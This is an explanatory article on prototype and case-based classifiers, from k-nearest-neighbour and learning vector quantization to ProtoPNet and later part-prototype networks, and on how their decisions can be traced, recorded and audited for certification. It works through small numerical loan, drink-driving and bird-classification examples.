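# Explainability of prototype and case-based classifiers for certification and review

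## What is a prototype or case-based classifier, and who needs to read its decisions?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, a medical scan or a loan application, to one of a fixed set of classes. Prototype and case-based classifiers store reference examples with known classes, compute how far a new input is from them, and give the input the class of the closest ones. Because the distances determine the class, an operator can report each decision as a list of examples, labels and distances. Most current image classifiers are instead neural networks with tens of millions of numerical parameters, from which nobody can read the reason for a decision.

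People also classify by comparison. An ornithologist, for example, compares particular markings on a bird with those of species she already knows. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of open problems in the field, uses this example to introduce the subject. It divides classifiers that work this way into nearest-neighbour and prototype techniques, which differ mainly in what the system keeps in memory.

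### Cases and prototypes

The k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges developed in 1951, stores every training example with its label as a case. It involves no training in the usual sense. When a new input arrives, the program computes its distance to every case, normally the Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences between features), and returns the majority label among the k closest cases. Suppose k is 5, and of the five closest past loan applications, four are labelled "refuse" and one "grant". The classifier returns "refuse", and the explanation consists of those five applications with their labels and distances. The only other factors in the decision were the choice of k, the choice of distance, and the fact that every other case was farther away.

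The word "case" comes from case-based reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence that took shape in the 1980s. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, described a cycle of four steps, which Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, summarise as retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. The system finds the most similar past case, applies its solution, modifies that solution where necessary, and keeps whatever may help next time. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier only retrieves and reuses. It copies the neighbours' label, so a person has to notice any important difference between the new input and those neighbours.

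Computing the distance to every stored training example is slow when the training set is large. The nearest neighbours may also be poor representatives of their class, according to *Interpretable Machine Learning*, so a list of them explains little. A nearest-prototype classifier avoids both problems by storing a small set of labelled reference points, called prototypes, each of which stands for many training examples. It gives an input the label of the closest prototype. The explanation is that prototype and its distance from the input. An operator can add the distance to the nearest prototype of another class to show a reader how close the decision was.

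A prototype can be a real training example that an algorithm selects or a point that it computes. *Prototype selection for interpretable classification* (2012) explains that letting prototypes lie anywhere can reduce classification error but can also make them harder to interpret. For example, if each training example represents an English word, a computed prototype may be a blend of hundreds of words, from which a reader would learn little.

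Learning vector quantization, which Teuvo Kohonen introduced in the late 1980s, is the best-known method that computes them. In the original version, training starts from a set of labelled prototypes and goes through the training examples one at a time. For each example x, the algorithm finds the nearest prototype w. If the labels agree, it moves the prototype a small fraction ε of the way towards the example:

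w ← w + ε(x − w)

If they disagree, it moves the prototype away by the same rule with a minus sign. Nova and Estévez (2015) observe in *A Review of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers* that the resulting prototypes are typical members of their class, whereas a support vector machine, a rival method of the same period, retains the extreme examples near the boundary between classes. A prototype that has moved during training no longer coincides with any particular training example. An operator can still display it as a picture or a row of feature values, but a certifier cannot trace it to a real patient or applicant and pull that person's file.

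Later versions also learn the distance. In the matrix variant that Nova and Estévez describe, the distance between an input x and a prototype w is (x − w)ᵀΛ(x − w), where Λ = ΩᵀΩ and training adjusts Ω. This is the squared Euclidean distance between x and w after both are multiplied by Ω. If Λ is diagonal, the distance has one weight per feature. These weights belong in the explanation alongside the prototype, because a reader cannot reproduce the distance without them.

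### Networks that compare embeddings

A neural network can replace Ω. This network, called an encoder, turns each input x into a vector φ(x), its embedding, and the classifier measures distances between embeddings. *Interpretable Machine Learning* treats learning a distance and learning an embedding space as mathematically the same, because one can always define the distance between two inputs as ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖. They differ for the reader of an explanation, who can inspect a diagonal matrix of a dozen weights but would find a deep encoder as opaque as any other deep network.

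Researchers accepted the opacity of deep prototype networks because simple prototype classifiers do badly on complex data. In *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*, Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024) explain that the simple classifiers are less accurate than deep networks and that prototypes in the input space require many parameters. With one prototype per class on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, learning vector quantization needs 150 million parameters, against 26 million for the well-known deep network ResNet50. They consider a deep prototype network at best "partially interpretable", because people can inspect the final comparison but not the encoder.

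The same paper counts LeNet5, a network from 1998, as the earliest deep prototype network, because its last layer compared each input with a stored model of every class. The current line of work began in 2018, when Li and colleagues built a network that classified handwritten digits by their distance to 15 learned prototypes. To make the prototypes visible, they used a decoder, a second network that turns embeddings back into images, but it failed to produce realistic images when the training data were natural photographs. A single distance between a whole input and a whole prototype also doesn't show which parts are alike. *Interpretable Machine Learning* gives the example of a strawberry cheesecake recipe, which resembles a plain cheesecake recipe in one part and a strawberry pancake recipe in another.

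In *This Looks Like That* (preprint 2018, published 2019), Chen, Li and colleagues answered both difficulties with ProtoPNet, a part-prototype network that scores an image by how closely its patches match stored patches of training images. For a bird photograph, the explanation is roughly that the head resembles one stored sparrow's head, the wing bars resemble other stored wing bars, and the similarity scores add up to "clay-coloured sparrow". Each similarity score is calculated from a distance, with closer matches scoring higher.

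| Classifier | What it stores | What it compares | What the explanation consists of |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-nearest-neighbour | Every training example with its label | The input with every case | The k closest cases, their labels and distances |
| Nearest-prototype, including learning vector quantization | A few labelled prototypes per class, plus any learned feature weights | The input with every prototype | The closest prototype, its label and distance, and any weights |
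| Network comparing whole inputs | An encoder and the embeddings of cases or prototypes | The input's embedding with the stored embeddings | The examples or decoded images for the closest embeddings, with distances |
| Part-prototype network | An encoder, embeddings of image patches, and class weights | Every patch of the input with every stored patch | Matched pairs of patches, similarity scores and weights |

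ProtoPNet has had many successors. *Birds look like cars* (2025) calls it the most popular interpretable deep learning architecture and lists versions for text, medical images and vision transformers, a newer type of image network. That popularity is among researchers. In *This looks like what?* (2025), Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues surveyed 53 papers on part-prototype models from leading venues, 42 of them about images, and concluded that the models are still not widely adopted and often come second to opaque networks. The number of papers rose until 2023 and then fell. They suggest several reasons, including gaps in their own search and the difficulty of the remaining problems.

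### Examples that decide and examples that illustrate

A screen that shows a scan beside three similar training scans can come from two kinds of system. In a k-nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 3, the labels of those three scans determine the answer. Alternatively, a developer can add a search to an unmodified neural network to find similar training examples after the network has produced its answer. Researchers call this pairing a twin system and call such after-the-fact explanations post-hoc. Chen and colleagues write that ProtoPNet's explanations, by contrast, are "actually used during classification".

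The two arrangements look alike on the screen, but deleting the displayed cases from storage affects them differently. In the k-nearest-neighbour classifier, the next three nearest cases vote instead, and the label may change. No change to the search library can alter the twin system's label, because the network computes its output without using the library.

The same distances can be used to classify an input or only to illustrate a decision. One proposal that Poché and colleagues describe measures similarity on the last hidden layer of a trained network, just before the output. The nearest neighbours in that layer are part of the computation if they vote on the label, but if the network's own output layer produces the label, they only illustrate it, possibly badly. Poché and colleagues list several problems with such examples. A search on raw input features reflects the data more than the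 model. Where training data are sparse, the closest example may be far from the input. The network may also give the retrieved example a different label from the input it is supposed to explain, which would confuse the reader.

Retrieved examples still have value. In user studies that the same survey cites, people generally found similar examples more convincing than other forms of explanation. This can be helpful, but it can also mislead people when the examples had no part in the decision. Building examples into the classifier ensures that they take part in the computation, but people may still not understand much from them if the classifier uses a deep encoder.

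### Three readers

The certifier must establish whether a system meets its requirements for all the inputs it will receive in use, so seeing one decision with its neighbours helps her only a little. The stored collection is more useful, because she can check whether the labels are right and whether the cases cover the conditions of use. She can inspect every prototype if there are only a few per class, but with a million stored cases she will have to sample.

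A reviewer, such as a radiologist with a scan and a proposed diagnosis, has to decide whether to accept a single decision. Radiologists already compare suspected tumours with typical tumour images, so the format suits them, but they must do the revising that the classifier leaves out. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) explain that such a reader must be able to recognise what a prototype depicts, see how it resembles the matched region of the image, and follow how the matches produce the decision. If any of these steps fails, so does the explanation. A model can even reach the right class through prototypes unrelated to the object.

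A person affected by a decision, such as a refused loan applicant, asks why it was made. Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, compare two answers a case library could supply. A factual case is a similar customer whom the lender also refused. A counterfactual case is a similar customer who got the loan, perhaps because he asked for slightly less, which gives the applicant something to act on. Their other example is an app that estimates whether a drinker is over the limit. An 80 kg man who has had six units in an hour on an empty stomach is over the limit, but would have been under it if he had drunk them over an hour and a half.

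Such convenient neighbours are scarce. Keane and Smyth paired cases with different labels in 20 standard datasets and counted the pairs that differed in no more than two features, their standard for a good counterfactual. In nearly every dataset, these made up less than 1% of pairs. The count required feature values to match exactly, which is a strict test for quantities such as income, but they report that the share was still very low with a tolerance of 1%. The share of pairs somewhat overstates the shortage, because an applicant needs only one good counterfactual, and 1.5% of the 19 million pairs in the drink-driving data is still about 285,000. But the share rounds to zero in both credit datasets, which are the ones that resemble the applicant's situation.

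Keane and Smyth also assume a twin system, so "you were refused because a previous customer was refused" is a doubtful answer to the applicant's question. The previous customer's case was not used in the calculation that led to the applicant's refusal.

### Four properties and two kinds of certificate

These readers are likely to misunderstand one another unless they distinguish four properties. Traceability means that someone can recompute a decision from identified stored cases, distances and weights, and attribute it to them. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation shows what the model computed, whether or not the explanation looks sensible. Sufficiency means that every input matching the explanation receives the same decision. Correctness means that the decision matches the facts about the input. If a clerk mislabelled a stored case, a decision that relies on it can be fully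 traceable but still wrong.

The word "certificate" also needs care, because mathematicians and regulators use it differently. A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no change to an input below a stated size alters the decision. Saralajew and colleagues prove such guarantees for the version of their classifier without an encoder. Official certification is a formal finding by an authority or assessor that a system meets its requirements. An assessor may well accept a robustness certificate as evidence, but it proves only that the decision stays the same. If the classifier has labelled a malignant tumour benign, the certificate guarantees the same wrong label for every copy of the scan altered by less than the stated size.

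## How is a single decision traced back to stored examples?

Suppose a lender stores two past applications, each with two features: the number of missed payments and the outstanding debt in units of £10,000. Case A, labelled "grant", is at (0, 0). Case B, labelled "refuse", is at (3, 2), meaning three missed payments and a debt of £20,000. A new applicant has missed one payment and also owes £20,000, so the query is at (1, 2). A nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 1 computes two squared Euclidean distances:

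to A: (1 − 0)² + (2 − 0)² = 5

to B: (1 − 3)² + (2 − 2)² = 4

B is closer, so the classifier returns "refuse". Anyone with the three pairs of numbers can repeat the calculation and see what each feature contributed. Missed payments favour A by 3 and debt favours B by 4, which leaves a difference of 1 in B's favour.

Suppose the lender records debt in units of £20,000 instead. Every debt figure halves, which moves B to (3, 1) and the query to (1, 1). The squared distances become 2 to A and 4 to B, and the classifier returns "grant". The applicants have not changed, and both traces are complete and free of error, but the choice of unit decided the outcome.

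The usual remedy is to rescale every numeric feature to run from 0 to 1, as Cunningham and Delany (2020) do in their tutorial *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers*. This removes the effect of the unit, but the scale now depends on which cases are stored. With only A and B stored, B is again nearer to the query, at a distance of 0.44 against 1.11 for A. If the lender then adds a customer with three missed payments and a debt of £60,000, the debt range triples and A becomes the nearer case, at 0.22 against 0.44 for B. The added case is farther from the query than A or B and has no vote, so it changed the decision only by stretching the range.

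The distance formula can also change which stored example is nearest. Cunningham and Delany compare a point at (1, 1) with neighbours at (5, 1) and (4, 4). The neighbour at (5, 1) is closer under the Euclidean distance, at 4 compared with 4.24. If the formula uses cubes and a cube root instead of squares and a square root, the neighbour at (4, 4) is closer, at 3.78 compared with 4, because higher powers give more weight to the feature on which two points differ most.

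### What the record should hold

An auditor who wants to check the decision later needs more than the name of the winning case.

| Entry | In the worked example | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier and origin of each case that voted | Case B and the file it came from | Pull the file and check the feature values |
| Label of each case, and who assigned it | "Refuse" | Look for a labelling error |
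| Distances | 4 | Recompute them |
| Runner-up: the nearest case with another label | Case A, at 5 | See how close the decision was |
| Metric: features, units, scaling, weights, k and voting rule | Two unscaled features, squared Euclidean distance, k = 1 | Repeat the decision, or try a different scale |
| Version of the case base | The version containing only A and B | Confirm that no closer case existed that day |

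Systems often leave the runner-up class out of the record of a decision. Cummins and Bridge (2006), in *KLEOR*, a method for choosing explanatory cases, use an example to show why it belongs there. A classifier with k = 3 must decide whether a drinker is over the legal limit. Two of the retrieved cases were over the limit, each with a similarity of 0.4 to the query, and one was under it, with a similarity of 0.75. If each case's vote is weighted by its similarity, "over" wins by 0.8 to 0.75. A screen showing only the two supporting cases would hide both the narrow margin and that the most similar case was under the limit. Cummins and Bridge consider such an explanation misleading and, in some domains, dangerous.

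The voting rule needs an entry for a similar reason. Suppose the three nearest cases lie at distances 1, 3 and 3, and the closest has a different label from the other two. A simple majority vote chooses the label shared by the two farther cases. If each vote is instead weighted by one divided by the distance, a common alternative, the closest case wins by 1 to 0.67. The runner-up is also useful outside the audit, because half the gap between the two unsquared distances (about 0.12 in the earlier example) is the hypothesis margin, which robustness proofs rely on.

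### Correcting the case base

Suppose the auditor pulls B's file and finds that the lender had granted the loan but a clerk had entered the wrong label. She deletes B, reruns the query and gets "grant". She can then search the log for every other decision in which B voted. If the scaling is fixed and the search is exact, those are the only other decisions the deletion can change, because everywhere else the k nearest cases stay the same. For each of them, the program replaces B with the next nearest case and recounts the votes, which gives her a list of the applicants whose outcome depended on the clerk's mistake.

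The auditor can also use the log to find past decisions that a new case could alter. These are the decisions in which the new case would have been closer to the query than the farthest case that voted, so the distance from the query to that farthest case is worth logging too. But if the lender rescales features by the range of the stored cases, removing an extreme case such as B can change every distance in the system, and the auditor then has to rerun the whole log.

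In learning vector quantization, a single mislabelled training example may have shifted several prototypes slightly, and each later example moved them again. To find which decisions the bad example affected, the engineer has to retrain without it and compare all the old decisions with the new ones.

Finding the wrong labels is harder. Cunningham and Delany describe a rule, published by Dennis Wilson in 1972, that deletes every case whose label disagrees with the majority of its k nearest neighbours. It removes many errors, but it can also remove valid cases near the border between classes, and it cannot distinguish a patient with an unusual form of a disease from a typing mistake. It is therefore safer to have a person check the cases the rule flags than to delete them automatically.

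Hart's condensed nearest neighbour method starts with an empty set and adds each case that the set so far misclassifies. On some datasets this greatly shrinks the case base with almost no loss of accuracy, which is attractive to a certifier who wants to read all of it. However, a mislabelled case is likely to be misclassified by its neighbours, so the method tends to keep errors while discarding ordinary cases. The smaller case base may well have a higher proportion of wrong labels than the original.

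A certifier who can check only a few hundred labels could begin with the cases that influence the most decisions. Researchers in case-based reasoning use a related measure, the coverage set of a case, meaning all the other cases it can classify correctly. For a system already in use, the certifier could find these influential cases by counting how often each case has voted in the logged decisions.

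### Learned weights

Halving the debt figures has the same effect as multiplying the squared difference in debt by ¼. Relevance learning vector quantization learns such weights from the training data, so that they no longer depend on somebody's choice of unit. Fischer, Hammer and Wersing (2015), in *Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification*, set out the usual training rule. For each training example, let d⁺ be the distance to the nearest prototype of the correct class and d⁻ the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. The algorithm adjusts the prototypes and the weights together to reduce the total of

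(d⁺ − d⁻) / (d⁺ + d⁻)

over all examples, usually after passing each term through an increasing function. The fraction is negative exactly when the classifier gets the example right.

According to *Generalized Relevance Learning Grassmann Quantization* (2024), the learned weights, or relevance values, measure how important each feature is for telling the classes apart. These values describe the model as a whole. In a single decision, each feature's contribution to the distance between the input and a prototype is its weight multiplied by the squared difference in that feature, as in the comparison of A and B. Even a feature with a large weight contributes nothing if the input and the prototype have the same value for it.

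The full matrix Λ of matrix learning vector quantization also weights pairs of features. *Discriminative Subspace Emersion from learning feature relevances across different populations* (2025) defines the relevance of a feature as its entry on the diagonal of that matrix. A bar chart of these entries is a good summary, but it isn't enough to recompute a decision. In the loan example, suppose both diagonal entries are 1, as in the plain Euclidean distance, and both off-diagonal entries are −0.5. The distance to B is still 4, but the distance to A falls from 5 to 3 because the pair of features now contributes 2 × (−0.5) × 1 × 2 = −2. A is now closer than B, although the bar chart hasn't changed. The record therefore has to include the whole matrix, which for 100 features means 5,050 distinct numbers.

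Restricting the matrix so that it projects every input onto two or three dimensions makes it easier to inspect. A developer can then plot the boundaries between classes (*Visualisation and knowledge discovery from interpretable models*, 2020).

Relevance values can mislead even when the training has worked well. They are comparable only if the features share a scale. Doubling the unit of debt, for example, halves the figures, and debt then needs four times the weight to give the same distances. Relevance values can also mislead when two features carry the same information. If the lender stores income both per month and per year, each suitably scaled, only the sum of the two weights affects the distance. Training could put all the weight on one, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the other was irrelevant. Some versions learn a separate matrix for each prototype. The distances to the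 winner and the runner-up then use different matrices, so the record must include both.

### Inputs far from every case

Some case is always the nearest, however strange the input. If a typing error turns an application into one with 100 missed payments and £2 million of debt, the classifier returns "refuse" and offers B as the explanation. The simplest protection is to set a maximum distance. If the nearest case is farther away, the system returns no label and passes the application to a person. Distances suit this purpose because they have a fixed lower limit. A perfect match always has a distance of zero, as Saralajew, Rees and colleagues (2018) observe in *Prototype-based Neural Network Layers*.

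Fischer and colleagues distinguish two reasons for rejecting an input. It may be an outlier, unlike anything in the training data, or it may be ambiguous, lying close to the border between classes. They use a measure that they describe as covering both, called relative similarity. If d₁ is the distance to the nearest prototype and d₂ the distance to the nearest prototype of another class, it is

(d₂ − d₁) / (d₂ + d₁)

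The measure is close to 1 when the input nearly coincides with a prototype and 0 on the border. The system rejects any input that scores below a chosen threshold. The original loan query scores (5 − 4)/(5 + 4) = 0.11, and the application with the typing error scores 0.01 because its two distances are huge and nearly equal. But the measure is unreliable for inputs that are only moderately far from the prototypes. An applicant with ten missed payments and £70,000 of debt is at a squared distance of 74 from B and 149 from A, and scores 0.34. A threshold of 0.2 would accept this applicant, despite there being no case nearby, and reject the original query, which is close to one. Operators worried about unfamiliar inputs should also set a maximum distance.

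Every threshold rejects some correct decisions, which Fischer and colleagues call false rejects. They call rejected errors true rejects. A single threshold for the whole model works badly when one class is tightly clustered and another is spread out, because a threshold that suits the tight cluster can reject most of the loose one. They therefore also set a separate threshold for the region around each prototype. In their small invented example with three prototypes, allowing one false reject in each region gives 9 true rejects, while allowing all three in a single region gives 25. In their benchmark tests, separate thresholds helped simple prototype classifiers more than advanced ones.

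An applicant or reviewer may want to know why the system declined to decide. Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, explain this by finding the smallest change to the input that would raise its score above the threshold, using a measure that favours changing few features. With a threshold of 0.2, the original loan query is too ambiguous to decide. Counting only whole payments, one fewer missed payment would raise the score to 0.38 with the label "grant", and one more would raise it to 0.78 with the label "refuse". Both changes are the same size, so a program that reports only one omits an equally small change that leads to the opposite label. Artelt and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations are often not unique.

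### Which case to show

B determined the outcome of the loan query, but the applicant might not find B a convincing explanation. She had missed one payment and B had missed three, so she can object that B was a worse risk. The refusal would be much harder to dispute if she were shown a refused applicant with no missed payments and a smaller debt. In *Explanation oriented retrieval*, Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues propose showing such a case, one that lies between the query and the decision boundary, the surface that separates the classes. If a case closer to the boundary belongs to the class, the query should too.

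The three candidate cases serve different purposes. The nearest case belongs in the record because it took part in the decision. The nearest case of another class is the counterfactual, which shows what would have had to differ for the decision to change. The case between the query and the boundary is used to persuade. In a small test that Cummins and Bridge cite, an expert preferred it to the nearest case in eight of nine comparisons.

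The original method for finding such borderline cases required an expert to draw a curve for every feature and class, showing how useful a given difference would be in an explanation. Cummins and Bridge describe three methods that don't need these curves. The simplest finds the nearest case on the other side of the boundary, then picks the case most similar to that opposing case from those with the query's label. A stricter version also requires the chosen case to be more similar to the query than the opposing case is. The third looks for cases with as many feature values as possible between those of the query and the opposing case. They tested all three on records of 127 drinkers from Dublin pubs. The simplest found no suitable case for 20% of queries, the stricter one for 41% and the third for 24%. For those queries, the system used the nearest case with the query's label instead.

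Borderline cases have two drawbacks for an auditor. Mislabelled cases tend to lie at the edges of their class, so a method that searches there is more likely to pick one. The chosen case also may not have voted on the decision. Cummins and Bridge accept this as a minor loss of fidelity, which is reasonable if the aim is to convince a user of a correct decision. An auditor's screen should show which cases voted and which are there for comparison.

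The problem is worse when the classifier does not use neighbours at all. Dodge (2022) argues against case-based explanation in *Position*. He accepts that it is sound for k-nearest-neighbour classifiers but doubts that it is for most others. He cites an earlier study in which he and his colleagues examined a model that predicted reoffending. For 16% of the test data, fewer than half of the past defendants with identical features had the label that the explanation was meant to support.

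### Where the trace thins out

The loan example has two features. Cummins and Bridge watched an expert struggle to judge explanatory cases with 14 features, and some case bases have thousands. Hiding the less important features makes a case easier to read, but users may suspect that the system is concealing something. Distances also become less informative with more features. Cunningham and Delany show that similarities between objects vary less with 20 features than with 5, so the nearest case stands out less from the rest, and irrelevant features can influence the result as much as useful ones.

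Unrecorded features also cause problems because, as Dodge points out, leaving out a feature can reorder the neighbours. In the loan example, A is nearer than B if the debt figures are left out. Data about people nearly always omit something relevant, so a neighbour list can describe the computation exactly and still match the applicant with people who are not much like her.

A decision is harder to trace to individual cases when k is large. With k = 1, the auditor can say that B caused the refusal. With k = 101 and a vote of 70 to 31, deleting any one case does not change the outcome, and a list of 101 applications is more than most people will read. Cascione, Setzu and colleagues (2026) say in *Expanding Data-Agnostic Pivotal Instances Selection Models with Proximity Trees and Ensemble Learning* that the number of neighbours is typically between one and five. Their own classifier selects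 a few stored cases, called pivots, and arranges the comparisons with them in a decision tree. In their example with iris flowers, an input whose similarity to one pivot exceeds 0.89 is a Versicolor. Otherwise, an input whose similarity to a second pivot exceeds 0.85 is a Virginica, and anything else is a Setosa. The explanation is short, but for a Setosa it contains no matching example, only two flowers that the input does not resemble closely enough. Without a reject rule, the tree would also label a flower that is not an iris as Setosa if its similarity to both pivots was low.

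In a case base with many thousands of entries, tree-shaped indexes can find the exact nearest case without checking every one, but they lose their advantage beyond about 20 features. On a credit dataset with 23 features, Cunningham and Delany found them slower than an exhaustive search. Operators of large systems may therefore use approximate search, which is much faster but may miss the true nearest case. This hardly affects accuracy, because a close neighbour usually has the same label as the closest one, but the record may name the wrong case as the nearest. An auditor who repeats the decision with an exact search could find a different nearest case, so the record should also identify the search method and the index it used.

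The stored cases may describe real people. Dodge warns that a combination of details such as gender, race and date of birth can identify someone even after the operator removes the name. A lender may be able to show A's and B's files to an auditor under a duty of confidentiality, but not to the applicant, who would then receive labels and distances she cannot check. If the person described in B has the file deleted and the lender keeps no copy of the old version, nobody can recompute the decisions that used B.

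## What changes when the distances are measured inside a neural network?

In the loan example, someone had already chosen two features that mattered. A photograph consists of thousands of brightness values, and comparing them one by one ignores what the picture shows. For example, a strip of four pixels with a bright spot in second place can be written as 0, 1, 0, 0. If the spot moves one pixel to the right, the squared distance between the old strip and the new one is 2. The squared distance from the old strip to an empty one is only 1, so a nearest-neighbour classifier would match the spot with a blank picture rather than with the same spot slightly moved. Birds turn their heads and perch in different places, so two photographs of one species can be far apart when compared pixel by pixel.

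Pixel distance does poorly even on handwritten digits, which are centred on a plain background. Saralajew and colleagues found that a learning vector quantization model with two prototypes per digit classified 80.5% of the digits correctly. The accuracy of their own classifier without an encoder rose from 87.4% to 95.9% when they replaced the Euclidean distance with one that lets each prototype vary along learned directions. An encoder goes further by computing new features, which training adjusts to bring inputs of the same class close together.

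### From photograph to class score

Most later designs follow ProtoPNet. Chen and colleagues built its encoder from the convolutional layers of a standard image network, which apply the same small filters at every position, and added two more layers. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the encoder produces a 7 × 7 grid of vectors, one for each of 49 patches. Each vector has 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version. The prototypes are vectors of the same length, with ten for each of 200 bird species, or 2,000 in total.

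The network computes the squared Euclidean distance d² between every patch vector and every prototype, which makes 98,000 distances for one photograph. It converts each distance into a similarity score:

log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The logarithm is natural, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero when the match is perfect. With ε = 0.0001, a squared distance of 0.1 gives log(1.1/0.1001) = 2.40, and a squared distance of 0.5 gives log(1.5/0.5001) = 1.10. A perfect match scores 9.21, and a squared distance of 10 scores 0.10. The score rises fastest as the distance approaches zero. Reducing d² from 0.01 to 0.001 adds 2.2 points, while reducing it from 0.5 to 0.1 adds 1.3. Readers therefore cannot treat the scores as percentages or assume that a score of 6 means twice the resemblance of a score of 3.

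For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 scores. That score measures how strongly the part appears anywhere in the photograph, and the display highlights the patch that produced it. The network discards the other 48 scores, so it does not directly check whether the matching head is above the matching feet.

Each class score is a weighted sum of the 2,000 scores that remain. Suppose there were only two prototypes, the head of a clay-coloured sparrow at a squared distance of 0.1 and the head of a Brewer's sparrow at 0.5. Training starts with a weight of 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between a prototype and any other class. The two class scores are then:

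clay-coloured sparrow: 2.40 − 0.5 × 1.10 = 1.85

Brewer's sparrow: 1.10 − 0.5 × 2.40 = −0.10

The last step, called softmax, exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total. It gives the clay-coloured sparrow a probability of about 88%.

### Training and projection

Chen and colleagues train the network in three stages. In the first, they hold the class weights fixed and adjust the encoder and the prototypes together. The training objective penalises wrong classifications and has two further terms. The cluster term reduces the smallest distance between any patch of a training photograph and any prototype of the correct species, and the separation term increases the smallest distance between any patch and any prototype of another species. A photograph satisfies the cluster term if one of its patches is close to one prototype of its species, so the other nine prototypes need not match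 anything in it.

After this stage, a prototype is a list of numbers with no picture attached. The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from any training photograph of the same species, so each prototype is now the embedding of a known patch in a known photograph. The auditor can retrieve the photograph and check its label, as she did with Case B's file. Retraining the encoder changes the embedding of every patch, so the prototypes no longer match their patches and the engineer has to project again.

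Moving the prototypes also changes the scores, and Chen and colleagues prove a limit on this change. Their theorem covers photographs that the network classified correctly before projection. It requires that each prototype's nearest patch in the photograph stays the same and that the prototypes move only a little. With the theorem's free parameter δ set to 0.5, a prototype of a wrong species may move by at most about 18% of its distance from its nearest patch. With ten prototypes per class, the theorem then guarantees that the decision stays the same if the winning class leads by at least 2 × 10 × log 2.25, or 16.2 points. The required lead is at least about 13.9 points for any δ.

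That lead is large, because a single perfect match scores about 9. The theorem also assumes that the weights between a prototype and other classes are 0, but the paper's procedure does the first projection while those weights are −0.5. An engineer will learn more from measuring accuracy before and after projection than from the theorem.

Projection does not guarantee that the patch shows anything relevant to the class. In *Birds look like cars*, Hubert Baniecki and Przemyslaw Biecek trained three bird classifiers and replaced their prototypes with the closest patches from photographs of cars. After refitting, the best of the three still classified 85.7% of bird photographs correctly, against 87.2% with bird prototypes. The smallest network's accuracy fell further, from 84.5% to 77.8%. In one decision, the most important match was between a bird's eye and a headlight. A certifier would have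 had to look at the patches to notice the problem, since they all came from real photographs and the accuracy figure would not have alerted her.

In the third stage, Chen and colleagues keep the encoder and prototypes fixed and refit the class weights, with a penalty that pushes the weights between a prototype and other classes towards zero. This is meant to avoid explanations such as "this is a sparrow because it does not look like a woodpecker". Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, could not reproduce this effect when those weights started at −0.5, so they started them at 0. Some negative weights still appeared, about one for every four positive weights on the bird data.

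### Variants and their explanations

ProtoTree (2021) replaces the weighted sum with a decision tree. Each branching point compares the image with one prototype, and the explanation is the path the image takes through the tree. This path is much shorter than a sum of 2,000 terms, but some steps may record that a part is missing, as with the Setosa flower that resembled neither pivot.

ProtoPool (2022) lets species share prototypes. Schlinge and colleagues needed 205 prototypes for the 200 bird species, which a certifier could inspect in an afternoon. ProtoPool also subtracts a prototype's average score over all patches from its highest score. If one patch scores 4 and the other 48 score 0, the result is 3.92. If every patch scores 4, the result is 0. This discourages prototypes that match plain sky or foliage everywhere. A match with a shared prototype no longer identifies a single species,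 so the reader must also consult the weights.

ProtoViT (2024) uses a vision transformer as its encoder and builds each prototype from up to four small patches, which can match separate places in the new image. The score is the sum of four cosine similarities, which each measure the angle between two vectors, so it ranges from −4 to 4. The patches can follow the shape of a curved wing or a long tail better than a single square can. ProtoViT keeps the projection step.

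The encoder in PIP-Net (2023) produces a grid with several hundred numbers per patch. PIP-Net treats each position in that list of numbers as a prototype instead of projecting prototypes onto training patches. A softmax makes the numbers for a patch add up to 1, which encourages each patch to belong to a single prototype. During training, the network sees two altered versions of the same photograph and has to assign matching patches to the same prototype, so that a change of lighting does not change the explanation. To show what a prototype means, the developer displays training patches that score highly on it. Unlike projected patches, these examples do not supply the numbers used in the calculation.

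*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026), the newest design for images, takes this further. It fixes the prototypes before training as perpendicular directions, five for each class, and trains the encoder to fit them. The explanation shows where in the image each of the five prototypes responds most strongly. The prototypes can't be traced to stored examples, but the developer can display similar regions from other images beside the explanation.

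Some networks still compare whole inputs, as the 2018 digit classifier did. This suits data without obvious parts. Developers have also defined parts in data other than photographs.

In *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data*, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) divide each measurement in a patient's record into ranges and let the network select small groups of features, such as fever together with a raised marker of inflammation. A small encoder embeds each group, and the network compares the embedding with prototypes. After training, they replace each prototype with part of a real patient's record. A doctor can read such a prototype more easily than an image patch of feathers, but she should check the ranges, because training chooses their centres and puts each boundary halfway between two of them. If the centres for blood glucose are 5 and 7, the boundary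 is 6, whether or not any guideline uses that threshold. The abstract describes the network's accuracy as competitive with that of widely used models.

*ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) learns prototypes from unlabelled heart traces, treating different recordings from the same patient as versions of one input. It then assigns a fixed number of prototypes to each diagnosis and projects them onto real traces with that diagnosis. According to the abstract, this outperforms prototype networks trained on labels when labelled data are scarce, with as few as 256 examples. The same prototypes can be reused for a new list of diagnoses, so an auditor needs a record of which prototype was assigned to which diagnosis, and when.

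Other developers leave the encoder unchanged. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (Vasilakakis and Iakovidis, 2026) applies a foundation model, a large network that others have trained on a broad collection of images, to endoscopy images of the digestive tract. The method groups the model's patch vectors into 5 to 15 prototypes per class and turns similarities to these prototypes into rules with terms such as "low" and "high". With an encoder trained on endoscopy images, the rules came within a few points of conventional classifiers that used the same embeddings. A certifier can examine a fixed encoder once instead of a new one for every task.

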